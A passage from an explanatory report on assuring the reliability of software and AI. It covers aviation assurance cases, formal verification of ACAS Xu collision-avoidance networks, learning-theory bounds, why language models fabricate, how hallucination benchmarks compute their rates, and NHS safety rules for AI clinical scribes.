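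Each stage assumes that the future will resemble the past. A software update, a new kind of route, a security threat or a slow build-up of data in memory could make that assumption false, so the assurance case must address each one. A failure would also interrupt the argument. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents promptly, and the FAA can then order a correction or ground the fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the other aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect.

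Koopman, who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. The table above supports his objection, since without a prior, 10,000 failure-free hours leave a 91% chance of a failure during the first 100,000 hours of service. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence. They agree with him that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and falls as experience accumulates.

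Whether this risk is tolerable depends on the period considered. The worst-case chance of a failure over the first year is under 4%, below the roughly 10% that the official requirement allows a large fleet over 30 years. But the chance of a failure in the first hour of service could be as high as two in a million, about 2,000 times the official rate. A passenger on one of the first flights might reasonably care more about the first-hour figure.

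### How far to trust the prior

The method assumes that software failures come from a limited number of separate faults, each either present or absent. The best-known evidence for this comes from Adams, who published data on large IBM systems in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in his data each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. This is consistent with a program having a few faults that often cause errors and many that rarely do, which are hard to find by testing. A fault that causes an error once in 5,000 years has a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in a year's test on one machine, yet if its effects were catastrophic, its rate would be more than twenty times the 10<sup>-9</sup> limit.

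Adams's data also show that after a long history of fixes, some large systems reached a point where another fix was as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. Removing a fault therefore does not always bring the software closer to being fault-free.

Even if the picture is right, someone has to justify the 95%. By the track-record formula, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see 18 successes in a row to reach 95%, and each success would have to be a program known to have no relevant fault, which is hard to establish. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. For example, nobody was collecting data on how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby trace aviation's accident record to bad requirements rather than bad verification. That record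 is a good reason for a high prior on the verification, but it doesn't justify 95% specifically.

The requirements are a weaker point, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Accidents can also arise from unexpected interactions among components that all work as specified. In either case, the code can pass every check in DO-178C and the aircraft can still crash. The prior has to allow for this. If experts are 95% confident that the code meets its requirements but only 90% confident that the requirements are safe, and the two judgements are independent, the prior falls to 85.5%. The worst-case chance of another 10n clean hours then drops from 96% to 89%, so the worst-case chance of a failure roughly triples.

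## Formal proofs about neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers developed formal methods for code that people write. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on thousands to billions of numerical weights that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. Researchers have nevertheless proved safety properties of some networks. The best-known of these networks are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft.

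The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a table that gave the best action for each combination of sensor readings. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that the table took up more than 2GB, which was a worry for certified avionics hardware. The developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to replace it, which need less than 3MB in total. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, that many failure-free encounters, drawn at random from real use, would support a bound of about two failures per million encounters at 95% confidence. But a network gives an answer for every point in a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, and Katz and colleagues also wanted to rule out bad advice between the tested points.

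Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It produces a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. It selects which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

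### How the solver works

Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise, it outputs zero. Under this rule, called ReLU (rectified linear unit), every unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly.

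One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Let R be the set of inputs that count as directly ahead, defined by limits on the five inputs, and let s be the score of each piece of advice. The property is then:

for every x in R, s<sub>clear</sub>(x) > min{s<sub>weak left</sub>(x), s<sub>weak right</sub>(x), s<sub>strong left</sub>(x), s<sub>strong right</sub>(x)}

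The solver, called Reluplex, searches R for a violation, meaning a point where no other advice scores lower than "clear of conflict". If it finds one, the property is false and engineers have a counterexample to examine. If it proves there are none, the property is true throughout R.

A toy network with one input and two units shows how the search can cover infinitely many points. Its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver then splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If it is off, x is zero or negative and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every x in the range, so the property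 is true.

With 300 units there are 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method fast on every network. In practice, Reluplex avoids most of the splits into on and off cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing them. It splits on a unit only after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that the unit must be on or must be off. After splits on about a tenth of the units, this narrowing often settled all the rest.

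| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | True for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both true for all 42 networks tested |
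| Intruder near, approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | True for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested |

Three other properties, each of a single network, were also true. The checks in the first row of the table took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits.

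The two false results had different causes. In the last row, the counterexample was an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. In the second row, the networks were acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away.

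Even the properties that were proved true concern only the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether a drone that follows it actually avoids the other aircraft. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed. They added safeguards against accumulated error, but acknowledge that this approach does not guarantee that every answer is correct.

### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu problems have since become a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included 186 of them, with a time limit of just under two minutes each. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. As in the toy example, it calculates limits on each unit's output, carries them through the layers to get limits on the final output, and splits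 the problem into cases when the final limits are too loose. It uses a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. However, each proof about it would cover only slight changes to the pixels of one particular picture. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The benchmark for them uses two image classifiers that its designers kept shallow and narrow, with only about 70,000 parameters each.

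Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers marked one of the winner's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 94 of those from the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT. The organisers do not have the correct answers to most problems, so they detect a false proof when another program produces a valid counterexample. An error that no competitor exposes can go unnoticed. In the longer term, they want each program to output a proof that others can check.

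### What a proof adds to a bound

The failure probability p from the reactor example is an average of f(x), the chance of failure on demand x, weighted by the operational profile π. A proof for region R means that f(x) is zero everywhere in R, for the kind of failure that the property describes. Only demands outside R can then fail, so

p ≤ 1 − π(R)

If proofs cover the regions containing 99.9% of real encounters, the network violates the property in at most one encounter in 1,000. This bound requires an estimate of the 99.9% but not of how encounters are distributed inside those regions, so it is less sensitive than random testing to errors in the operational profile. Confidence in the bound also depends on whether the verifier is correct, whether the property captures what people need, and whether the network on the aircraft is the one in the proof.

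### The obstacle of scale

*Reluplex* dealt with 300 units, and a language model has vastly more. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that the next token from GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and tiny by current standards, would stay the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the input text. With changes of up to 0.002, the researchers certified 54% of 50 samples. Some of the certificates turned out to be wrong, so they raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2, which removed the errors they had found and cut the certified share to 40%. Because they chose the multiplier by experiment, the certificates for that 40% are still weaker than proofs.

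Each of these certificates covers one token. A clinical summary may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. The changes the certificates cover are also much smaller than the difference between two patients' records, so certifying individual records would leave nearly all future records uncovered. Still, verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and faster hardware and better algorithms may continue to reduce this obstacle.

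### The obstacle of specification

Even a verifier that could instantly handle any network would need a property to check. For ACAS Xu, the property is a set of inequalities over the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and the developers also had a lookup table to compare the network with. For a clinical summariser, the property would have to be roughly that every patient record supports every statement in every summary the model can produce from it. The records and summaries are strings of tokens, and nobody has a formula over tokens that is true exactly when a record supports a statement. "No known allergies" may be a correct summary of one record but a fabrication when produced from another in which a nurse left the allergy field blank.

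Random sampling adds a difficulty because a language model typically gives every token a probability above zero. A program that samples from the full vocabulary can therefore, in principle, produce any text, including false statements. A property that rules out all fabrications is then false, so the proof would instead have to limit the probability of a fabrication for each record, which is harder than proving the absence of violations. An operator can avoid this problem by always taking the most probable token, but still has to define what counts as support.

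Developers could try to prove a narrower property that a formula can express, such as that every drug dose in the summary also appears in the record. This would be useful, but a summary could still attach a correctly copied dose to the wrong drug. If a short program can check the property on a finished summary, running it on every summary is much easier than proving that the model will always pass. Alternatively, developers could use a second model to classify whether the record supports each statement. The proof would then establish that the summariser's statements are always classified as supported, but it would not rule out fabrications that the second model misclassifies.

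In safeNLP, the competition's only language benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden units then sorts the lists into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But the box may exclude other rephrasings and include sentences with different meanings. The proof does not establish how well the box matches the meaning, and this gap would remain even if the classifier were perfect.

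### How aviation bodies are extending certification

Aviation regulators face a milder version of the specification problem. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements, as they do for conventional software. Its approach therefore includes "learning assurance", which covers the data and learning process as well as the finished system. Developers must define the system's operating conditions and show that their data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on new inputs and under disturbances. EASA's MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) studied practical methods for three parts of this task: generalisation to new inputs, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness.

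EASA has developed the approach in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. The first appeared in December 2021. Issue 2 (March 2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but is limited to machine learning, including deep learning. It leaves large language models for a later issue.

The draft of Issue 3 came out on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft covers them. According to the essay, the draft would allow off-the-shelf models, subject to careful evaluation and strict limits on how critical their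 function is. The essay also reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits.

Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the proposal gives technical guidance on making AI trustworthy, in line with the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

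The industry has no published equivalent of DO-178C for learned components either. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in America, are jointly writing one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents to follow in June 2027. The planned documents include an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, but none is specifically about language models.

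### Bounds from learning theory

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on its training examples. Learning theory can quantify this with a generalisation bound. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean explored such bounds in a joint project on a network for visual landing guidance. The bounds are attractive because developers usually have far more training data than test data, so a bound based on training performance might be tighter than one based on testing.

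Suppose a network makes no mistakes on m training examples, all drawn independently from the operational profile. The zero-failure rule does not apply directly, because training selected this network for doing well on those very examples. Let N be the number of different networks that training could have produced. Any one network with a failure probability above ε gets all m examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−εm</sup>. The probability that at least one of the N networks is that bad and still makes no mistakes is therefore less than N e<sup>−εm</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives the bound at confidence C:

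ε = [ln N + ln(1/(1 − C))] / m

If the developers fixed the network before anyone looked at the data, N is 1 and the bound at 95% confidence is about 3/m, as in the zero-failure rule. The ln N term raises the bound to allow for choosing the network after seeing the examples.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, the number of possible networks, N, is 2<sup>416,000</sup>, and ln N is about 288,000. To bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, the network would then have to make no mistakes on 288 million training examples, compared with 2,995 fresh test cases. With no mistakes on a million training examples, the bound is 29%. If the network makes some mistakes in training, the bound is the training error rate plus √(ε/2), where ε is the bound for a network that makes none. For a million examples, this adds 38 percentage points to the training error rate.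 For GPT-2, the same calculation requires almost three trillion examples without a mistake.

The bound is loose because it has to cover every network that the parameters could encode, including those that memorise the training examples and fail on everything else. Training may rarely produce such networks, but the calculation doesn't account for that. Sharper versions group together networks that behave almost identically, or give more weight to simpler ones. These can reduce the ln N term considerably, but for large networks the bound is usually still far above the failure rate in a fresh test. A developer who wants a bound of one in 1,000 does better to keep 3,000 cases out of training and test on those.

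Even a tight generalisation bound might not limit how often a language model fabricates. Basic training reduces the model's errors in predicting the next token of existing text, so the bound would limit its errors in predicting new text of the same kind. To bound fabrication, developers would need examples in which a reliable judge had marked each statement as supported or fabricated.

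## Why language models fabricate without having a bug

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on a network's error rate, but learning theory can also set a lower one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses learning theory to show that ordinary training produces fabrications even when the code is correct and the training text contains no mistakes. The paper extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

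"Why Language Models Hallucinate" sets out to explain a familiar behaviour. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From writing statements to judging them

The result applies to base models, which are the product of pretraining. In this first stage of training, the network learns to match the probabilities of text in a huge collection. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training.

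Sort all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with a task they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees one statement at a time. Half the statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E, and the classifier has to tell which are which. Any base model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, and rejects it otherwise. The bound is then:

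err ≥ 2 err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- δ is the calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements with the total probability they have in the training text.

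The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, a calibrated model must give all the rejected statements together about the same probability that those valid statements have in the training text. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must fall on errors.

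For facts that follow no pattern and never appeared in the training data, the classifier can do little better than chance. Then err<sub>iiv</sub> is close to one half, and nearly everything the model writes about those facts is wrong.

Pretraining keeps δ small because it adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible. If the model assigned the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve the fit, so a well-trained model has little gap left.

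### Facts that appear once

A birthday example shows how to estimate the bound. Suppose a collection of text states a birthday ten times: Einstein's five times, Darwin's three times, and those of two private people once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, or facts that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. According to an estimator devised by Alan Turing, this is also roughly the probability that the next birthday mentioned belongs to someone new. Other people's birthdays don't help predict a new person's, so a model that names a date for that person will be wrong 364 times in 365.

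Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated base model should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact guarantee depends on N:

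| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate when sr = 20% and δ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

These figures assume that people ask questions in the same proportions as in the training text, and that each answer is random and independent of the others. They also assume that the model answers from memory. A clinical summariser is given the facts, so its error rate can't be calculated from the singleton rate. The general bound still applies, but using it requires knowing how hard it is to tell a supported summary from an unsupported one.

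The two versions of the theory also define errors differently. *Innovation* explains that the earlier framework, which it uses, has no notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if the source documents could contain it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces anything absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. In the 2025 version, errors can be any set of outputs, including one that a regulator chooses.

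A language model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant facts. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the errors of nine Qwen and Llama models on short factual questions. In 16% to 47% of the errors, a share that rose with model size, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that begin the correct answer. In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split a probability of about 0.5 among "Saint", "St" and a third opening, so the program chose the first token of a wrong answer, which had the highest single probability at 0.31. These percentages may overstate how often the correct answer was available, because the same first token can also begin a wrong answer, as "Adam" begins both Adam Smith and Adam Levine. In about four-fifths of the cases, the program chose a correct first token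 and went wrong later.

### Models that abstain

The theorem does not make fabrication inevitable. A program never fabricates if it replies "I don't know" to everything, answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest, or only repeats error-free training text. The theorem implies that any base model without errors must be badly calibrated, but developers can deliberately break calibration in post-training. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

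However, a model that abstains can also refuse questions that have answers. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question but also 36% of the answerable ones. A limit on fabrication therefore needs to be paired with a limit on refusals as well as omissions.

Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication persists after post-training because of how models are usually scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a question asks for someone's birthday, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who optimises for the benchmark will favour guessing. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Their argument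 is based on incentives, not on an experiment in which different scoring reduced fabrication.

They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

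Some leaderboards have since changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, now uses a score in its Decision Index that rewards well-judged confidence as well as correctness. Its main index gives a 10% weight to the share of factual questions a model answers correctly and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Under this weighting, a model with the same results as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gains from an extra answer only if that answer has a better than 58% chance of being right. However, HLE-Diamond, another question-answering test in the main index, still gives credit only for correct answers.

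### The bug-based model of failure

Much of classical software assurance relies on a simple model of failure. A program fails on a fixed set of inputs, F, and its failure probability is the probability that a real demand falls in F. Each fault accounts for part of F. Repairing a fault removes that part and, if the repair is good, leaves everything else unchanged. The number of faults is finite, so there is some chance that none are left and F is empty.

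A language model fits this description poorly. Because its output varies from run to run, a record that it usually summarises correctly is neither inside F nor outside it. Always choosing the most probable token would restore a fixed F, but without a complete specification nobody could say exactly which inputs belong to it. If the program samples from the full vocabulary, every false statement has some probability, so the model cannot be free of failures.

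Retraining that corrects one answer can also spoil others, because answers to unrelated questions share the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on new facts at first reduced its hallucinations and later increased them.

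Language models can still have ordinary bugs. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, imagines a data-preparation script that replaces every C++ output command with the Python equivalent. A model trained on the result would consistently write faulty C++. Programmers could find the bug, correct the script and retrain the model. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would still fabricate even if its training data were flawless.

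In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) think that something like the bug-based model applies again when the use is narrow enough. They expect failures in a fixed deployment, such as reviewing one type of contract, to fall into a few recurring types, though they accept that no finite set of fixes can cover a model in open use. In one study they cite, two error types made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on a set of programming problems. Developers could then fix one type at a time, for instance by giving the model a Python interpreter for arithmetic. By their approximate formula, fixing the five most common of 17 types would remove 57% of failures, and fixing the ten most common would remove 81%.

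This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it does not bound the error rate. The rare types of failure are hard to discover, since finding five more takes about 15 times as many observed failures. A type of failure is also broader than a fault. One of the two types in the programming study, the assertion error, means only that the program's result failed a check, which can happen for many reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the finite list is an assumption and that nobody has yet measured whether new types stop appearing within a single deployment.

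### Which classical tools need bugs

| Tool | What it relies on | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability growth model | Each repair removes a fault and leaves the rest alone | Retraining can add errors as well as remove them |
| Structural coverage | Faults lie in code that the tests might miss | A single answer runs nearly all the code |
| Prior probability of no faults | The program may never fail | The model can always fail |
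| Random testing | Each demand has some probability of failure | None in the formula, but the tests need a representative profile and a reliable oracle |

Developers can plot the error rates of successive language models as they would in a reliability growth model, and the trend may well continue. But language models have no stock of remaining faults on which to base that prediction, so the next version could be worse at the task a particular customer cares about.

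Structural coverage fails for a different reason. The code that runs a language model repeats much the same multiplications for every token, so testers could execute nearly all of it with one question. Right and wrong answers take the same path through the program and differ because of the weights and the input, which a coverage report doesn't measure.

As the reactor example showed, random testing works without any assumption about bugs, but it is slow. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check a summary, checking the 3,000 error-free summaries needed for a bound of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take 250 hours. A bound of one in a million would take three million summaries, or about 125 years of full-time work, and the developer would have to start again after retraining the model.

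### Losing the chance of perfection

The conservative Bayesian inference that reduces testing for flight software depends on θ, the prior probability that the program has no relevant faults. For a language model that can always fabricate, θ is zero, and the formula for the chance that the next m demands are all free of failures reduces to

e<sup>−λm</sup>

where λ is now the unknown failure rate per demand. The length of the clean run, n, has disappeared from the formula. The method takes the worst possible λ, and a high enough λ brings the result as close to zero as anyone likes. Without some other prior belief, it therefore guarantees nothing, however many tests the model has passed.

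One remedy is to ask experts how confident they are that the failure rate is low, rather than that it is zero. Suppose experts are 95% confident that a summariser fabricates in at most one summary in 10,000, and it then produces 3,000 summaries without a fabrication. The table compares its worst-case chance of continuing without a failure with that of a program the experts are 95% confident will never fail.

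| Further demands, after 3,000 clean ones | 95% prior that it never fails | 95% prior that it fails at most once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 98.7% | 73% |
| 30,000 | 96.4% | 4.8% |
| 300,000 | 95.3% | practically zero |

A component with a small but nonzero failure rate will eventually fail, so the chance of seeing no failures falls towards zero as the predicted period gets longer. This undermines the bootstrapping argument for gradually enlarging a fleet, which depends on a prediction that holds for ten times as long as the test.

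The weaker prior can still support a limit on the failure rate. In this example, the chance of a fabrication in the next summary is at most about 1.06 in 10,000. But nearly all of that assurance comes from the experts' initial belief, which they would have to justify. Aviation experts can cite reviews of the requirements and code. For a language model, the best evidence is usually the test results of earlier versions, which may not apply to a retrained one.

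### Whether a model can earn assurance credit

Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude that strong assurance of the model itself is infeasible, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of training examples, and cannot understand its internal workings well enough to justify confidence that few faults remain. They regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative and would rather trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that check its output.

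They are more open to claims at the lower end of their scale. For systems in general, they think statistical testing and operating experience can produce a plausible assurance case at modest criticality, if some analysis supports the assumptions. For a language model, this approach might justify a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands. The analysis would have to cover the test equipment as well as the product, and rule out effects that build up over time.

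The opposing view is that trained components can earn assurance credit themselves, through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in safeguards and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective. They complain that its supporters often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible, or how confident we need to be that it will not occur. But they see merit in both approaches when applied well, and describe a spectrum of positions that differ in how much credit they give the trained component.

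The disagreement is largely about what evidence justifies credit. A proof that an aircraft network cannot give bad advice in a region is a good reason to give it credit there. Better training is evidence that a language model fabricates less often than before, but it does not by itself set an upper limit on how often. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that much recent work on reliability has succeeded, but they do not consider it assurance without a justified limit on failures. A supplier who wants credit for a language model therefore has to measure its failure rate in the intended use.

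### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Published benchmarks do not provide that measurement. In AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, each model gets 3,000 questions once and cannot search. In October 2026, the firm reported hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, it added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

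*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. The denominator leaves out every question the model answers correctly. A model that got 99% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis gives enough detail to recalculate some of the rates. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. For both, the firm's overall score equals the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, within rounding. If the same holds for Claude Opus 5.5, whose overall score was 48, it answered about 65% correctly.

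| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |

Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's 59% probably amounts to no more than about 20% of all questions. The right denominator depends on how the figure will be used. Someone who reads every answer needs the last column, while a regulator who counts each question as a demand needs the second-to-last. Neither column shows how often a model declines to answer. Argon declined about half the questions and Carbon declined 37%.

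Other benchmarks use different denominators. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but their hallucination rates were 30% and 58.7% because Llama abstained more often. Those rates are shares of all questions. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, they would be 49% and 96%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts the times a model answered when it should have abstained.

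Even with a well-chosen denominator, these results would not bound a product's error rate. Carbon answered about 139 of the 3,000 questions wrongly. If the questions were a random sample of real demands, that would support an upper limit of about 5.3% on the error rate at 95% confidence. But Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy when it updated the test, so the set is deliberately harder than a random sample of the subject. A hospital summariser that works from patients' records would face different demands, and its true error rate could be above or below that limit.

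## Measured errors in AI-written clinical notes and their safety cases

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition transcribes the consultation, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, which the clinician should check before it enters the patient's record. Some products also draft referral letters or suggest clinical codes. Several research teams have counted scribes' errors by comparing each note with the conversation behind it. English hospitals also have to prepare a safety case for any scribe they use, which raises the question of whether those safety cases use the measured error rates.

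### The English rules

Two NHS standards cover the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a product, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Their current versions date from 2018, and NHS England concedes in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address the risks of AI and ambient voice technology. NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has strengthened this kind of duty to full compliance and extended it to IT suppliers, but the stronger duty is likely to apply only once NHS England revises the standards. The consultation on that revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. NHS England asked 41 questions, including whether its implementation guidance should extend to AI, but did not propose a limit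 on error rates in any of them.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, whose third version appeared on 29 July 2026, is more specific. It tells hospitals to ask suppliers how often their products make errors and omissions, to define their own measures of accuracy, and to audit notes using data collected independently of the manufacturer. It gives 99.9% as an example target for system availability, but no figure for accuracy. A hospital can therefore follow both standards and the guidance without stating a limit on how often its scribe fabricates information.

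On the same day, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes and summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device unless its maker claims that it guides diagnosis. Scribes that suggest diagnoses are devices, as are those that save their notes and order tests without review.

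Suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I medical devices to join the NHS's list of scribes, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Critics also object that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. The MHRA itself names hallucination as a hazard. It regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and expects manufacturers to design hazards out first.

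### The hazard log and its grid

A hazard log lists the ways a product could harm a patient, with the causes, the possible effects and the controls for each. An entry for a scribe might read "the note records a drug dose that nobody mentioned", with clinician review as the control. The assessor rates the hazard's severity and likelihood, then reads the level of risk from a grid. This one comes from a safety case in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

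| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
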